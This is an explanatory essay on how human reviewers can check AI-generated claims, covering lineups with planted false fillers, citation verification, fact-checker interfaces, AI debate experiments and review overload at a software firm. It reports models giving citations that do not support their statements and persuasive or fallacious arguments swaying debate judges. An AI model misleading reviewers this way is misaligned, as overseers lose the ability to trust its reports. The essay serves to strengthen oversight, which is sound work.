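An organisation can split a long report into closed questions, but the report's conclusion can be misleading even when every sentence is accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a related approach, in which a model divided each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but did not raise it on tasks that involved spotting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model passed people questions about the gardening advice, but none about whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously.

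Some claims don't need a lineup because a program can check them. Lean is a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to judge the argument, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. A theorem that uses this subtraction may therefore be true but not the one the mathematician wanted. A lineup might help a person confirm the match by showing the statement in ordinary words beside four formal versions, three of them with known flaws.

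Tests for ordinary software are less conclusive than a Lean proof, because they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

### An example: checking citations

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of seven language models. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of responses. Even with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements from OpenAI's GPT-4o lacked support. Newer models may do better, but a citation is still weak evidence that the source supports the statement. The paper also describes a study in which whether a model attached a citation was separable from whether its statement came from the cited passage.

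Suppose a reviewer checks 200 sentences that a model has written, each with a citation. For each sentence, the reviewer sees four passages in random order and picks the one that supports it, or answers "none". One is the passage the model cited, and the other three are near-misses that don't support the sentence. If the sentence says that a drug prevented strokes in people over 70, the near-misses might describe the drug's effect on heart attacks in that age group, its effect on strokes in younger people, and a stroke trial that hasn't finished. The cited passage corresponds to the suspect in a lineup, and the sentence corresponds to the probe image.

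The reviewer chooses the cited passage for 120 sentences, a filler for 24 and "none" for 56. Some of the 120 acceptances are probably lucky errors, in which the cited passage doesn't support the sentence but the reviewer happened to pick it over the fillers. The filler choices give an estimate of how many:

lucky errors ≈ r × F ÷ m

F is the number of filler choices, m is the number of fillers in each lineup, and r is how tempting an unsuitable cited passage is compared with an average filler. If all four passages are equally tempting, r is 1 and the estimate is 24 ÷ 3, or 8, so about 7 per cent of acceptances are wrong. If the cited passage is twice as tempting as a filler, r is 2 and the estimate is 16, so about 13 per cent are wrong.

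Both estimates are probably too high, because they treat every filler choice as a response to a bad citation. A reviewer may also mistakenly pick a filler when the cited passage does support the sentence. In that case there is no corresponding error of picking the cited passage by luck, since picking it would have been correct. The next table shows one way the 200 answers could have come about.

| Citations | Cited passage chosen | Filler chosen | "None" |
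|---|---|---|---|
| 150 good ones | 115 | 9 | 26 |
| 50 bad ones | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| All 200 | 120 | 24 | 56 |

The organiser can estimate lucky errors only from the 15 filler choices on bad citations. Dividing those by three gives 5, not 8. In a real review, the organiser would see only the bottom row, but could estimate the number of filler choices on good citations by planting citations known to be good. The correction can be large, since participants in the fingerprint experiments by Rath and colleagues picked a filler in 35 to 41 per cent of the lineups that contained the right print.

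Chance adds more uncertainty. A reviewer who averages 24 filler choices per batch could easily make 15 or 35 in a single batch. The estimate also applies only to the whole batch, so it can't show which acceptances were lucky.

The lineup can also make reviewers miss good citations, just as fillers made people miss correct candidates in the experiments with fingerprints and faces. In this example, the reviewer fails to accept 35 of the 150 good citations.

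### Finding convincing wrong answers

Language models are trained to produce likely text, so their false claims tend to sound reasonable. Similarly, a close non-match in a fingerprint search looks right because the search selects for similarity. If the fillers were obviously wrong, the false claim would be the only plausible choice, like an innocent lookalike in a badly matched lineup.

For citations, other passages in the cited document are a good source of near-misses. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that AI models checking legal citations tended to accept a citation to the right case but the wrong page. People may make the same mistake.

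The organiser has to make sure that the fillers are wrong. This can take more work than checking the original citation, although one clear difference, such as the wrong age group, is enough to show that a passage doesn't support the sentence. Some passages are hard to classify. In *GANDR* (2026), a paper on AI-generated legal answers, two people with legal training judged whether sources supported 148 statements, without knowing what an automated checker had decided. They could answer "supported", "partial", "unsupported" or "miscited", and they agreed on 131 statements. An organiser could use a passage as a filler only when two people independently agree that it doesn't support the sentence, and could give reviewers the option "supports part of it".

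Fillers made by altering the model's own claim can reveal which claim is the model's. Suppose the model wrote that a trial had 240 patients, took place in Spain and ended in 2019. If one filler changes the number, a second the country and a third the year, then "240", "Spain" and "2019" each appear in three of the four options. Only the model's version contains all three, so a reviewer could find it without reading the evidence. The same happens with code if each filler is a copy of the model's program with a different bug.

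Sharing the altered details among the fillers solves this problem:

| Option | Patients | Country | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's claim | 240 | Spain | 2019 |
| Filler | 240 | Italy | 2021 |
| Filler | 310 | Spain | 2021 |
| Filler | 310 | Italy | 2019 |

Each detail now appears twice, so reviewers can't identify the model's claim by counting details. The organiser still needs to check the fillers against the source, in case the model was wrong and one of the altered versions is true.

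Writing style may also reveal which options are fillers, especially if people write some options and a machine writes others. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of social reasoning for AI models, includes questions with one wrong answer written by an expert and two written by a model. When the models tested answered these questions wrongly, they picked the expert's wrong answer 22 per cent of the time and each machine-written one about 39 per cent of the time on average. An even split would have been 33 per cent each. Human reviewers might choose differently, and the machine's answers may have been more plausible. Either way, an organiser can't assume that fillers from different sources are equally likely to be chosen.

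A version of the mock-witness test would help detect these problems. People who haven't seen the evidence would guess which of the four options came from the model.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

When good fillers aren't available, one option is to have the reviewer answer from the evidence before seeing the model's claim. In the revenue example, the reviewer would look up the figure in the accounts and type it in, and a program would compare it with the model's. The question must not contain the answer, so "What was the revenue?" is better than "Was the revenue £41 million?" Answering first is practical for short answers, but a reviewer who had to write a whole summary before checking one would save no time by using the model. In the medical trials, judging first also tended to make people less likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong.

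Another option is to let AI find the evidence but hide its conclusion from reviewers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people checking sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of reviewers saw different parts of this output. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

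Unaided reviewers correctly judged 71 per cent of the sentences that the fact-checker had got right and 62 per cent of those it had got wrong. Reviewers who saw only the search results and quotations correctly judged 79 and 64 per cent. Those who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86 per cent when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided reviewers when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right without reducing it when the fact-checker was wrong.

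When the researchers returned to the same pool of reviewers, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than reviewers who had no help. An organisation that adopts such a tool should therefore keep testing whether it helps.

The interface can also hide which system wrote a claim and how confident it sounds. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people relied too heavily on a verdict that came with a confidence score. The harm from a verdict alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The scores matched the fact-checker's actual accuracy fairly well, so the interface could delay them, like the similarity scores in a face search, instead of discarding them.

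Confident wording is harder to remove than a score. A program could rewrite every option in the same plain style, but someone would have to check that it kept important qualifications. For example, "the drug may prevent strokes" needs different evidence from "the drug prevents strokes."

### Arguments for two opposed answers

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend when an opponent could point out its flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser told to argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the rest.

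Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the most encouraging result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. The AI debaters had the full text and argued for three rounds, and a tool marked whether their quotations from it were genuine. Later experiments used different material.

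| Experiment | Questions | With a single adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories hidden from the judge | From 60% to 78% | From 60% to 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | From 61.4% to 60.0% | From 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | From 51.3% to 48.8% | From 41.3% to 57.6% |

The table gives the judges' accuracy without and with help. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the 60 per cent is the accuracy of people who saw only the questions and answers. The other experiments recorded each judge's opinion before and after receiving help.

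Genuine quotations may explain much of the large improvement Khan and colleagues found. They warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct. An AI judge's accuracy fell when they made single advisers more persuasive, but rose when they made both debaters more persuasive. So a better model may be more likely to mislead a reviewer who hears only one side.

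Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Single advisers did the most damage to judges who had started with the right answer. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49 per cent of these judges' final answers were right.

A real model isn't wrong half the time, however. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend false answers weakens the method that researchers compare with debate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with a single adviser gave the right final answer in 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser was right, but in only 37 per cent when it was wrong. If the adviser were right 90 per cent of the time and judges reacted in the same way, they would be right about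 79 per cent of the time, which is better than the 70 per cent they achieved with debate. But they would still catch only 37 per cent of the adviser's errors, compared with about 70 per cent in a debate that didn't reveal which answer the model preferred.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic adviser. They told 192 people that a language model was usually, but not always, right, and gave each person four hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model's own answers were right on three of the four. All participants could question the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers.

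People who read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. On the questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others. But they also moved less towards the model's answers in general, so they may have become more reluctant to agree with it without getting better at recognising its errors.

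The newest comparison, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reports five experiments with 507 people. Debate raised their accuracy, but only to 57.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Combining independent votes after the debate raised accuracy to 62.5 per cent, while discussion among the judges did not improve it. When AI models were the judges, debate made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more accurate but Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, much less accurate.

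Persuasive style can also distort a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems argue over who committed the crime in detective stories with known solutions. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to exploit people's attachment to the first information they hear. Across 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary variation in style probably matters less. But a company that trains models to win over human judges would select persuasive arguments in much the same way.

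Debate also lacks the main safeguard of a lineup, because neither answer is a filler.

### The closest test of a lineup

No published experiment appears to have tested a lineup of language-model claims, with fillers known to be false and a reviewer who doesn't know which claim is the model's. The closest is another part of the study by Xu and colleagues, who gave people the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. The model was uncertain on all the questions used, which came from sets covering science, fact-checking, long documents and deception.

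Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's 37.7 per cent. People improved by 17.4 points on questions where the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also tended to favour the first answer on the screen, even when the second was right.

A lineup would shuffle the answers and include fillers. The experiment by Xu and colleagues doesn't show whether these changes would help people catch more of the model's errors.

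### Claims that reviewers can't judge

A lineup can show that a reviewer doesn't understand a claim, but it can't provide the missing knowledge. Before receiving any help, participants in Xu and colleagues' study answered 38 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for the model. Across all the tasks used in the comparison, the model was wrong and most reviewers were right on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The participants weren't experts, and specialists would do better in their own fields.

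If reviewers often pick fillers in a lineup of scientific claims, the organisation needs better-qualified reviewers. It could also ask for a different kind of evidence, such as a calculation that a program can run. Splitting a hard question into easier ones doesn't always help. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it lowered accuracy on the graduate-level science questions by about 42 points, although they tried it on only a few of them.

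### More claims than people can read

Even capable reviewers can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where programmers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

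| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed careful reading, but much of the extra work seems to have received little attention.

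The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. He and colleagues caution that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. AI tools now do some of the reviewing, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found no sign that they remove the difficulty of keeping up. One developer described checking an AI comment by opening the code it referred to and reaching an independent conclusion, which is sensible but takes time.

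Lineups would make this shortage worse if organisations used them for everything. At three minutes each, the 200 citations in the earlier example would take ten hours to review, plus the time to find 600 fillers. An organisation whose models produce 20,000 citations a month could run lineups on a random sample of 200. If the reviewers judged all of them correctly and a quarter were bad, the sample would give the overall share of bad citations to within about six percentage points. The sample would not catch bad citations among the other 19,800, so the organisation would also need to review every claim that a serious decision depends on.

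He and colleagues recommend that companies plan for reviewing code as carefully as for writing it. They suggest deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and tracking the code that people no longer check.
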